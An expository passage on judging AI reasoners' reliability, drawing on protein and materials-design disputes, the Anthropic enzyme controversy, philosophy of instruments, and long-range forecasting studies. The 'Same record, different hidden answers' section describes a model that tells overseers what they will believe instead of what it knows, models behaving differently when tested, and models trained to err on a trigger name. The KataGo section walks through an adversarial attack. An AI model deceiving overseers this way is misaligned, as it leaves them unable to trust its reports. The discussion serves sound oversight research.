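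AlphaFold earned its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and AI systems have since moved from predicting natural proteins to designing new ones. pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* describes a test in which Anthropic's research tool designed proteins to stick to 15 targets. Two outside companies helped test the designs in the laboratory. When the tool handled all the targets in one session, 26.7% of the designs worked with one model and 22.6% with another. The rate rose to 35.1% when the tool handled each target separately. In a typical design campaign, 10 to 15% of designs work.

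These figures are more informative than a single successful protein because they count the failures. But some of the targets came from design contests, and in four of the six contests the AI had access to other people's entries. It was told not to use them, but that is a weak safeguard against leakage.

### Crystals that a computer approved

In November 2023 *Nature* published two papers on new materials. Their claims looked much weaker after other scientists examined them. In the first, Google DeepMind reported that its system GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, and listed about 380,000 of them as the most stable. GNoME proposed structures, and a standard physics calculation then estimated their energy. A crystal counted as stable if it did not tend to break down into other known materials.

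As confirmation, DeepMind reported that laboratories elsewhere had independently made 736 of the structures. Those cases are evidence, but a judge can infer little from them about the other 99.8%. Chemists tend to make materials that are easy to make and resemble familiar ones, so the 736 are far from a random sample. The 0.2% is not a success rate either, because nobody had tried to make most of the rest. A judge would learn more if an outside laboratory tried to make a hundred structures picked at random.

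In 2024 the materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's list and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were minor variations on known materials, and others contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, which would make them impractical. Their criticism was mainly that the predictions carried little risk of being wrong. Predicting that a known crystal will remain stable when one element is replaced with a close chemical relative is not very bold, even if the prediction is correct.

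The second paper described A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, which tried to make 58 predicted compounds and reported making 41 of them in 17 days. This list did include the failures, but the problem was how the successes were confirmed. A-Lab identified its products by shining X-rays through the powder and having software interpret the pattern. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues reanalysed the results in 2024 and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

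Their main explanation was that the predictions assumed perfect order, with each element in its own position in the crystal. In real materials, two elements often share the same positions at random. Many of A-Lab's supposedly new compounds were probably known materials of this disordered type. The software that checked the products compared them with the predicted ordered structures, so it repeated the mistake. A-Lab's developers replied that they had wanted to show what an automated laboratory could do, and accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better.

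If the critics are right, the success rate for new materials was zero rather than the apparent 71%, although the robots did make something in most cases. The dispute concerns systems from 2023, and laboratories now use more capable ones, but a better reasoner doesn't by itself make a checker more independent.

### Anthropic's enzyme and the Copenhagen drafts

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), published on 23 September, presented the first result from the company's new biology laboratory. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes, and biologists first noticed it as an odd repeating pattern in DNA. Anthropic had Claude search for new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

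About 950 copies of Claude worked for 21 hours. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, they found more than 200,000 reverse transcriptase genes and picked 20 for closer study. One copy noticed a repeating stretch of DNA beside an unusual reverse transcriptase gene in viruses that infect bacteria. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, names the system ART. Each repeat is about 200 DNA letters long, and a second gene of unknown function lies next to the repeats.

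The announcement contained several claims, and the evidence for them varies:

| Claim | Evidence by early October 2026 |
|---|---|
| The repeats exist beside the enzyme gene | Anyone with the DNA sequences can check |
| The repeats produce small RNA molecules | Seen in data from a 2022 experiment and in Anthropic's own test |
| The enzyme is active and uses those molecules | Not shown |
| The system can edit genes | Not shown |
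| Claude found the system without other people's unpublished work | Disputed |

The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports Anthropic's statement that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and the extra protein. For the second row, Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that the team reused published measurements of a virus that infects bacteria, then put the repeats into *E. coli* and again found small RNA molecules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the finding "preliminary" but said it might be a new gene-editing mechanism. Shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly after the announcement, although no experiment had tested that possibility.

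Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who had recently completed his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that the group had been sharing its research with Claude. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* adds that Mestre had uploaded drafts of his thesis and manuscripts. He said the group had identified the RNA molecules more than a year earlier, from the same 2022 data.

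Mestre told CNN that the two results were "essentially the same finding", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. He said he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work. He raised the possibility that information from it had reached the model in training. He thought it more plausible that the search had involved more existing scientific knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them.

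If Mestre's group found the system independently, its work supports the biological claims but weakens Anthropic's claim to be first. Someone judging the reasoner is concerned instead with whether Claude already had the answer. Even a 10% chance that it did would reduce the 69% in the original example to 54%.

Anthropic's best evidence that Claude didn't simply recite a finding is the record of its work. Yoon and colleagues report that Claude identified the system by reading the DNA directly and noticing the repeats, and they traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This makes recitation less likely, but a model that had learned from a draft about these enzymes might also look at the right stretch of DNA first, and the reason may not appear in its working notes. Anthropic also collected and interpreted this evidence itself.

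Mestre's preferred explanation leaves it unclear whether the judge is testing Claude alone or Claude working with experts. People at Anthropic chose the enzyme family and the database, and tested the result. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. The success is good evidence about what Claude can find with such a team, but weaker evidence about what it would find for someone without their expertise.

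The judge should also ask about the other candidates on the shortlist. If outside biologists examined all 20 and found several new systems, the search would look much more impressive than if ART were the only one. Nobody yet knows what ART does, so Anthropic could publish Claude's predictions, with a probability for each, before the next experiments and let another laboratory test them. The Copenhagen group could seal its own predictions on the same day.

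## Argue from tested conclusions to untested ones

A judge who has scored a reasoner's settled claims usually cares more about its open ones. Transfer means that a reasoner's reliability on the kinds of claim a judge has tested extends to kinds that nobody has tested. Galileo had to argue for transfer when he asked people to believe what they saw through a telescope.

### The telescope and the heavens

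In 1610 Galileo saw points of light beside Jupiter and announced that they were moons. Nobody could travel there to check that the telescope hadn't produced the lights itself. Kitcher's *Real Realism* (2001) takes Galileo's reply to this doubt as a model for trusting a method beyond the point where people can check it, and calls it the Galilean strategy.

*Success, Truth, and the Galilean Strategy* (Magnus, 2003) describes how Galileo argued from the telescope's reliability on Earth to its reliability in the sky. He could point it at a distant building, and anyone could confirm the details by going closer. Once it had passed such tests in Venice, nobody doubted that it would work in London. Galileo then tried to show that the sky was no more of a special case than London. People with ordinary sight could use the telescope to see details in the sky that people with the sharpest sight could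 see without it. He also recorded changes in the heavens, which his opponents believed to be unchanging.

In general form, the argument has two premises:

1. The method gives correct answers up to and along the blurred boundary between what people can check and what they can't.
2. The existing reasons for thinking that the boundary matters are mistaken.

The conclusion is that the method also gives correct answers beyond the boundary. Magnus thinks a sceptic can fairly ask for more, because the second premise requires only that nobody has a good reason to expect failure. He adds a third premise, that there is a positive reason to expect success. For a telescope, the reason is that the tube and glass are the same whether it points at a ship or at Jupiter.

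Scientists can also extend the boundary in stages. They can make a series of metal grids, from one that anybody can see down to one too small for anyone to see unaided, and check that an optical microscope shows them all correctly. They can then compare an electron microscope with the optical one at sizes where both work and, if they agree, trust the electron microscope at smaller sizes.

A saved copy of an AI model also stays the same from one question to the next. But it may use quite different computations for a tax question and a question about colds, whereas a telescope bends light the same way wherever it points. This makes the third premise weaker for a model than for a telescope. A judge can strengthen it as the microscopists did, by testing the model on a series of claims, each a little harder to check than the last.

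### Success without truth

Kitcher also applies the strategy to scientific theories. He argues that when people can later check whether a successful theory was true, they usually find that it was. He concludes that a successful theory about things nobody can observe is probably at least roughly true. He counts a theory as successful only if people can use it to predict or control events over a wide range of cases, at tasks where mistakes would show, and without relying on errors that cancel each other out. These restrictions exclude cases like Magnus's example of a smoker who quits because he believes that evil aliens will otherwise strike him down.

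Magnus accepts the strategy for instruments but rejects this step. Theories, unlike telescopes, are not physical objects, so the third premise needs some other support. Even if successful theories about visible things usually turn out true, that alone is no reason to expect the same of successful theories about invisible things.

Egg's *What Is Kitcher's Real Realist Really a Realist about?* discusses Augustin Fresnel's nineteenth-century wave theory of light, which made very good predictions although it assumed that light travels through an ether that doesn't exist. Kitcher replies that Fresnel could have made the same predictions without the ether, so their success supported only the assumptions needed to make them. Critics answer that people can identify those assumptions only with hindsight. A judge may not even know what an alien reasoner's assumptions are.

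*Scientific Realism, the Galilean Strategy, and Representation* (Suárez, 2009) defends a more modest conclusion, that the strategy can justify belief in unobservable things but not the belief that our descriptions of them are even approximately true. For example, Galileo announced that Saturn was triple. He had seen something real beside the planet, but it was the rings. Similarly, a judge may have good reason to believe that a reasoner has detected something real without accepting its account of what that is.

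### Trust in a process nobody can follow

Computational reliabilism is a theory of when people are justified in believing a computer's results without being able to follow how it reached them. Durán and Formanek (2018) developed it in *Grounds for Trust* for simulations with too many steps for anyone to go through. On their account, researchers are justified in believing a result if it came from a reliable simulation, meaning one that tends to give true results. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compared a reliable process to a good espresso machine. If a good cup came from a reliable machine, the next cup is likelier to be good than if it came from a bad machine by luck.

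Durán and Formanek also expect researchers to give reasons for calling a simulation reliable, and name four places to find them:

- tests of the code against the mathematics and of the results against measurements
- agreement between models built in different ways
- the history of successes and failures with the same techniques
- the knowledge of experts

Two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak, but one predicted that 5 to 10% more of the population would catch the disease because it made simpler assumptions about who meets whom. Their agreement on the peak is reassuring to the extent that the two models don't share a mistake.

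*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and stresses that reliability is a tendency, not merely a track record. Its example is a program that two computer scientists trained in 2016 to tell photographs of criminals from those of other people. The program scored 0.954 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so they argued that overfitting did not explain the original result. Durán replies that the score does not justify believing that a person is a criminal because of their face. The program may have learned something about those particular photographs, and nothing known about faces and crime gives a reason to expect it to work on others.

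Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, object that a history of successful use and the trust of experts are good evidence only in fields with settled standards. Machine learning often unsettles those standards, so the theory may presuppose what it is meant to provide. The objection is even stronger for an alien, because nobody is an expert on aliens. Someone judging an alien can still compare its answers with measurements and build up a track record.

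Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, add that reliability depends partly on the user. If a rescue robot's screen displays "door, 100%", a beginner may be sure there is a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. A record that experts compiled may therefore not apply to the public, even for the same questions. Schmidt and Blatt also criticize Durán and Formanek for never saying how often a process must be right to count as reliable, and argue that the answer depends on what is at stake.

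### Which past claims count

Any claim belongs to many classes, and a reasoner may be more reliable in some than in others. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among these classes the generality problem. In an example from PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism*, a person's belief that they are looking at a computer can be classed as coming from seeing, seeing in good conditions, or seeing in good conditions at that exact place and time.

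Suppose a reasoner flatly asserts that a particular spray will prevent colds. Its record, with invented numbers, might look like this:

| Class of past claims | Settled | Wrong | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 1,000 | 30 | 3% | 2% to 4% |
| Claims about infectious disease | 100 | 8 | 8% | 4% to 15% |
| Claims about drugs for colds | 5 | 2 | 40% | 5% to 85% |
| Claims about this spray | 0 | 0 | unknown | unknown |

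The narrower classes are more relevant but contain fewer claims. The first row gives a precise rate for a class that is too broad, while the last row gives no rate. A sensible judge would probably start from the 8% and raise it somewhat because of the two failures with cold drugs, but there is no formula for how much to raise it. Newman (2009) argues in *The No-Miracles Argument, reliabilism, and a methodological version of the generality problem* that the same difficulty defeats attempts to use reliabilism to defend the step from success to truth.

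Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, are more optimistic. They argue that statistical methods can greatly reduce the problem across many predictions made at once, though not for a single prediction. For example, a judge with thousands of settled claims can require good calibration among disease claims, among drug claims and among claims about children, even where these classes overlap. The judge then no longer has to pick a single class, but still can't say which probability is right for one spray.

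### How much the error rate can rise

A judge who can sort claims into kinds can calculate how much worse a reasoner might do on the untested ones. Let tₖ be the share of tested claims that are of kind k, uₖ the share of untested claims that are of that kind, and eₖ the reasoner's error rate on it. Adding up over all the kinds gives:

tested error rate = Σ tₖeₖ

untested error rate = Σ uₖeₖ

If no kind is more than five times as common among the untested claims as among the tested ones, each term in the second sum is at most five times the matching term in the first. The total is therefore at most five times as large, and a 1% error rate becomes at most 5%. In this invented example, it rises by the full amount:

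| Kind of claim | Share of tested claims | Share of untested claims | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Company profits | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| New drugs | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Overall error rate | 1% | 5% | |

The 1% has to be the true error rate on tested claims, which a judge can only estimate. As calculated earlier, a reasoner that makes no errors on 100 independent tested claims could still have a true error rate of 3%, which would make the bound 15%. Lowering the bound to 5% takes about 300 independent tested claims without an error.

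The same reasoning works for Brier scores but is seldom useful there. Reasoner B has a good score of 0.112, but it could score as badly as 0.56 on the untested claims, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%. A judge who has enough settled claims of each kind, and knows what share of the untested claims each kind makes up, can do better by putting the error rate for each kind into the second formula.

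If a kind of claim was never tested, its error rate could be anything up to 100%. If a tenth of the untested claims belong to such kinds, the 5% bound rises to 15%, and if all of them do, there is no bound. Grote and colleagues make the same point about the mathematical guarantees in machine learning, which hold only when new cases come from the same source as the test cases. For instance, some early symptoms of COVID-19 lost their value as predictors when the virus mutated.

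The calculation also assumes that tested and untested claims of the same kind have the same error rate. Using narrower kinds makes this assumption safer. For example, if drug claims are easier to get right when they concern well-studied diseases, the judge should separate those claims from the rest. But narrower kinds also contain fewer tested claims, and some contain none.

The most dangerous kinds of case are those that nobody thinks to list. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) describes the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket on its first flight in 1996. Its guidance software included parts that had worked on every flight of Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after launch, Ariane 5's different flight path produced a number related to horizontal speed that was above 32,767, the largest value the software's storage format could hold. The conversion to that format failed,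 and the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself. Every earlier success had involved numbers within the limit, so numbers above it were an untested kind.

Durán uses the Ariane case to answer the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who argued that one sufficiently serious error can destroy trust in a system that is almost always right. Durán replies that such errors occur when one of the grounds for calling the system reliable is missing or faulty. A formal check of Ariane's reused code would have found the problem. Engineers could have done this because they could read the code, but someone judging an alien cannot do the same.

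### Neptune and Vulcan

The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used the same method twice, and we now know how both predictions turned out. By the 1840s, Uranus had strayed from the path that Newton's law of gravity predicted. Le Verrier assumed that the law was right and that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course, and he calculated where that planet had to be. In September 1846, Johann Galle looked there from the Berlin Observatory and found Neptune within one degree of the predicted place.

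Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune was precise, recorded in advance and very risky, but only part of the theory behind it was right. He put the planet's average distance from the Sun about a fifth too high and its mass at about twice the true value, and the two errors partly cancelled. Under Kitcher's restriction on errors that cancel, the discovery supported Le Verrier's claims about the planet's existence and position, but not the rest of his account.

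In 1859 Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was also slowly turning in a way the known planets couldn't fully explain. The unexplained part was about 38 arcseconds a century, or roughly a hundredth of a degree, and later astronomers put it at 43. He again inferred unseen matter, this time between Mercury and the Sun. That year a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun. Le Verrier visited him, believed him and announced a new planet, which became known as Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades, particularly during eclipses, and a few thought they had seen it. Le Verrier died in 1877 still convinced. In 1915 Einstein's general relativity accounted for all of the unexplained turning without another planet.

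Le Verrier's second argument looks sound for its time under the Galilean strategy, because all three premises seemed to hold. Newton's law had passed tests throughout the solar system, nobody had a good reason to expect it to fail near the Sun, and its success with Neptune was a positive reason to expect it to work again. But the conclusion was false. The strategy depends on the reasons people know, and nobody had yet thought of the reason Newton's law would fail near the Sun.

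The successful tests couldn't have revealed it, either. Einstein's theory adds about 43 arcseconds a century to the turning of Mercury's orbit but only about 0.002 to that of Uranus, which is far too little for anyone to notice. So although finding Neptune was excellent evidence about gravity far from the Sun, it was almost no evidence about the small correction needed close to the Sun.

Egg discusses the philosopher Kyle Stanford's argument that scientists often rule out all but one of the explanations they can think of and accept the one that remains, when the true explanation is one they never thought of. Le Verrier considered known and unknown planets, but not a new theory of space and time.

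The method is still useful. Physicists had observed that some energy seemed to vanish in a type of radioactive decay, and in 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed that an unseen particle carried it away. In the mid-1950s Frederick Reines and Clyde Cowan detected the particle, now called the neutrino, through the reactions it causes. Egg argues that their result was much safer than a general theory, because they only had to rule out other possible causes of particular signals in their detector. The inferences to Neptune and the neutrino became secure when someone detected them in another way, but the only direct evidence for Vulcan was Lescarbault's report and a few doubtful sightings.

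### How superhuman Go programs lost

KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program to beat it. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, which KataGo then fails to defend and loses. The attack works even when KataGo examines ten million positions before each move. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and beat a range of superhuman programs.

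KataGo's record against ordinary opponents was genuine, but it included few games like these. To use invented numbers, suppose a dangerous ring arises in one of every 10,000 ordinary games, and KataGo always loses when it does. Rings would then cause a loss in only 0.01% of ordinary games, which nobody would notice. But KataGo would lose every game against an opponent who could produce a ring each time.

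This can happen without an opponent. Suppose a reasoner rates 1,000 investments and gets 990 about right, but rates the other ten far too highly. A company that buys only the ten with the highest ratings may buy those ten. Although only 1% of all the ratings are badly wrong, choosing the highest can raise that share to 100% among the investments the company buys.

KataGo's developers tried to repair the fault by adding positions from the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that researchers then retrained an earlier attacker, which won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo. In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from that attack too. The researchers trained another attacker, which won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

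The repairs helped somewhat, since these win rates are lower than the original attack's against the unrepaired program. But the new rings had different shapes, including a larger and more oblong one, and people can easily handle all of them correctly. A judge who retested KataGo only on the original attack could have concluded that the fault was gone. Whoever repairs a reasoner should have someone else look for new variations of the failure, then test the reasoner on them.

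### Same record, different hidden answers

In the cases so far, somebody eventually found the fault. Two reasoners can also agree on every claim anyone can check and disagree on all the rest. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, discussed this in a 2020 essay, *Inaccessible information*. Suppose a model learns to predict what a woman called Alice will say. Anyone can compare its predictions with her words. If someone asks the model what Alice is thinking, it might report her thoughts or what she would say if asked. When she keeps something to herself, nobody can tell from her words alone which of the two it is reporting.

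*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, presents the problem as a thought experiment about a diamond in a guarded vault. An AI system runs the vault and understands everything that happens there, while its owners see only the camera images. They train it to answer the question "Is the diamond safe?" by rewarding answers that match their judgement. This training could produce either a reasoner that reports what it knows or one that predicts what the owners will believe.

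| What happened | Camera picture | First reasoner | Second reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Diamond | Safe | Safe |
| Open theft | Empty stand | Stolen | Stolen |
| Theft hidden by a fake picture | Diamond | Stolen | Safe |

If the owners can judge only the first two rows correctly, both reasoners have perfect records. Each correct answer was equally likely from either reasoner, so by Bayes' rule it leaves the odds between them unchanged. Even after a million correct answers, the owners know no more about which one they have than at the start. Both reasoners understand the vault perfectly well, so neither is a false expert.

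The owners' mistakes can make training favour the wrong reasoner. Suppose 1% of the training cases are hidden thefts in which the owners wrongly mark the diamond as safe. The second reasoner gets full marks for those cases, and the first loses marks for telling the truth.

It is reasonable to start by assuming that training should usually produce honest reporting because it is simpler, but the record doesn't provide evidence for that assumption. Christiano and his co-authors were not willing to rely on it, because a system that already has a detailed model of how people think might find it easier to predict their beliefs than to translate its own knowledge into their terms. They considered a series of training methods designed to favour the honest reasoner and described how each might still produce one that predicts what people would believe.

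The owners could tell the two reasoners apart with a better check than the camera, such as opening the vault on randomly chosen nights and examining the diamond. If hidden thefts happen on 1% of nights, they would need to open it on about 300 nights to have a 95% chance of finding one. Finding a single hidden theft would expose the second reasoner, as long as it answered without knowing that the vault would be opened. Researchers have found that AI models can often recognise when someone is testing them, so a judge can't assume that a model answers the same way in tests as in use.

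Another approach is to look inside the model. In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the question. A simple program could still usually recover the right answer from the models' internal activity, though it did somewhat less well on questions harder than those it had learned from. The researchers could measure its success because they knew all the right answers. On a question that no person can answer, they would have to apply the Galilean argument to the program itself, and trust it because it had worked on questions they could check.

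## Does short-range accuracy predict long-range accuracy?

Most claims in a track record were settled soon after they were made, but many of the conclusions a judge cares about concern events decades away. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), which counts anything beyond five years as long-term, suggested investigating whether good short-term calibration goes with good long-term calibration. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) states that extending track records to long-range questions "remains an open problem".

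Two projects have produced direct evidence. The first has outcomes from 25 years after the forecasts, but only a few dozen forecasters. The second has many more forecasters, but the answers to its long-range questions won't be known for decades.

### Nuclear weapons and borders after 25 years

In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked people how likely certain countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders, including successful secessions. The last forecast period ended in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

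Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Four of the first group and eleven of the second specialised in nuclear weapons, and nine of the second specialised in border disputes or secession. The rest were well-educated generalists. Participants spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so anyone who thought a risk was 3% had to round it down to zero. Zeros made up 65% of the answers.

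The table gives average Brier scores. The last column is for a forecaster who gives every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases that turned out to change, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Topic and horizon | Share that changed | Specialists | Generalists | Always that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
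| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The specialists did better than the generalists on nuclear weapons at every horizon. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to the declarations that happened and 9% to those that didn't, while the generalists gave 52% and 13%. The specialists had no advantage on borders, where they gave the changes that happened within 25 years an average probability of 37%, slightly less than the generalists' 41%.

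Accuracy also declined faster on borders than on nuclear weapons. Averaged over both groups, the Brier score worsened by about 0.005 a year on borders and 0.002 a year on nuclear weapons. Part of this decline is unrelated to skill, because more countries change over 25 years than over five, which makes it harder to score well. A measure of discrimination avoids most of this problem. It gives the chance that a forecaster rated a randomly chosen case where the change happened as more likely than one where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Between 5 and 25 years, the nuclear specialists fell from 0.98 to 0.97 and the generalists from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, the score fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

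So the group that was ahead at five years was still ahead at 25, and where neither group led early, neither led later. A judge would hope for this pattern, but it rests on very few events. The nuclear scores cover 126 combinations of country, year of asking and horizon. Only ten of these ended in a declaration, all from India, Pakistan and North Korea. Five of the ten come from Pakistan's 1998 tests, which followed India's by a few weeks, so the ten results may amount to only two independent events.

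The short and long horizons also overlap. A country that declares itself a nuclear power within five years has done so within 25. A forecaster who predicted in 1997 that Pakistan would test nuclear weapons got credit at all three horizons for one correct judgement, so accuracy may appear to last longer than it does.

### Objections to the 25-year study

The questions may have been too easy. Tetlock and colleagues chose borders and nuclear status because these change slowly, and they accept that this gave the forecasters a better chance. For example, nobody needed special knowledge to see that Sweden was unlikely to build a nuclear weapon. The result therefore shows that some long-range forecasting is possible, but not how many subjects allow it.

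The specialists' lead might also have come from the easy cases. Tetlock and colleagues checked this by keeping only the three countries that did declare, and the specialists still won. That check is poor because a forecaster who gave every country 100% would get a perfect score. They then added Iran, the most plausible near miss, and later further suspects such as Iraq and Libya. The specialists stayed ahead, which is better evidence because false alarms about those countries lower a forecaster's score.

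Iran could easily have turned out differently. The specialists gave it an average 52% chance of declaring itself a nuclear power within 25 years, and the generalists gave it 46%. If it had done so, the specialists would have scored slightly better and the generalists slightly worse. When Tetlock and colleagues counted Iran as a nuclear power from 2008, the specialists' advantage rose from 0.40 to 0.43 of a standard deviation. When they assumed that Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had followed, the advantage fell to 0.36.

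One of three commentaries on the study, Poast's *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* (2023), suggests that the nuclear specialists did better because bomb-making is technical. An outsider can follow a border dispute fairly well, but a newspaper reader following Iran's nuclear programme is likely to misjudge how hard the remaining steps are. In another commentary, Daniel Treisman explains the result by how regular the causes are. Expertise helps most with moderately regular processes, because everyone can predict very regular ones and nobody can predict very irregular ones. He also suggests that the effect of economic development on democracy may be easier to predict over the long range than the short.

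Etel Solingen proposed that the generalists had relied on one general theory, that states eventually build a bomb if they face nuclear-armed rivals and can afford one. The forecasts fit this fairly well. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, the reply by Tetlock and colleagues, reports that the generalists gave Japan and South Korea 10% each, compared with the specialists' 5%, and Saudi Arabia 14%, compared with 6%. But for the three countries that did declare, the generalists gave only 51 to 54%, compared with the specialists' 71 to 75%. The specialists seem to have known which pressures held countries back as well as which pushed them to build a bomb.

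Poast also doubts that yes-or-no forecasts are the right thing to score. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to large-scale war if NATO dissolved. NATO grew instead, so the forecast was never tested. Poast concludes that it was quite accurate, but a judge should record it as void. In their reply, Tetlock and colleagues agree that policymakers need to know what would raise or lower a risk, and say that forecasting research still offers them too little of this.

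These explanations came after the results, and different results could have been explained just as plausibly. Treisman's is probably the most useful for judging an AI system, because the judge can check in advance whether the same few causes will still decide the outcome in 25 years.

### Small errors that grow with time

If the chance of an event is f in each period and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is:

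1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

A 10% chance over five years thus becomes 19% over ten and 41% over 25. Most people in the study who began at 10% or more raised their later forecasts by less than this. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula, though the overall difference between specialists and generalists could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.31). The formula assumes a constant risk, so a forecaster who expects the danger to fade has good reason to depart from it.

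A reasoner can have a good one-year record and still make a large long-range error. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a reasoner puts it at 2%. This error raises the reasoner's Brier score by an average of 0.0001. By the sample-size formula used earlier for comparing two reasoners, a judge would need about 3,100 independent one-year claims of this type to detect it. Over 25 years, the true chance of the event happening at least once is 22%, but the reasoner's estimate is 40%.

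The 1997 group also forecast nuclear war. On average, the specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years at 11%, and the generalists put it at 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. But the specialists' forecast gave that outcome an 89% chance and the generalists' gave it 82%, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the specialists' figure by only 1.09. If a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse.

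Even a much stronger record would not have helped a judge with the longest forecasts, because the two groups gave nearly the same answers. For 50 years, the specialists said 29% and the generalists 30%, and for 100 years they said 40% and 42%.

Tetlock and colleagues projected the decline in accuracy forward by fitting a curve that starts at a perfect score of 0 and rises towards 1:

Brier score after t years = 1 / (1 + (t/α)^(−β))

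The constants α and β set how fast the curve rises. Always saying 50% scores 0.25. The nuclear specialists' curve stays well below that even after 100 years, while the curve for the border forecasts reaches it soon after 50. But each curve is fitted to only three horizons, so many other curves would fit as well. A score of 0.25 is also easy to beat when events are rare. If one case in ten happens, anyone who says 10% every time scores 0.09.

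### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics to answer 172 questions and try to persuade one another. Some questions were about the next few years, and others were about disasters as far off as 2100. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the questions were known, and the institute published the results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025).

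The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and specialists both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

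Both groups also underestimated AI. The table shows the average probability that each gave to the results that AI systems achieved.

| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
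| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The superforecasters had earned their title mostly by forecasting political and economic questions over short periods, and here they did worse than the specialists. The four misses are related, so they are weaker evidence against the superforecasters than four unrelated misses would be.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median specialist expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters had a median forecast of 0.32 million tonnes for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air that year, and specialists had a median of 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. A forecaster who was optimistic about technology in general would have done better on AI and worse on climate,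 and could have finished with an average score.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple programs, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. A forecaster can do well on such questions over a few years mainly by expecting little to change, but the same habit could lead to serious errors over decades.

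### What the near-zero correlations can show

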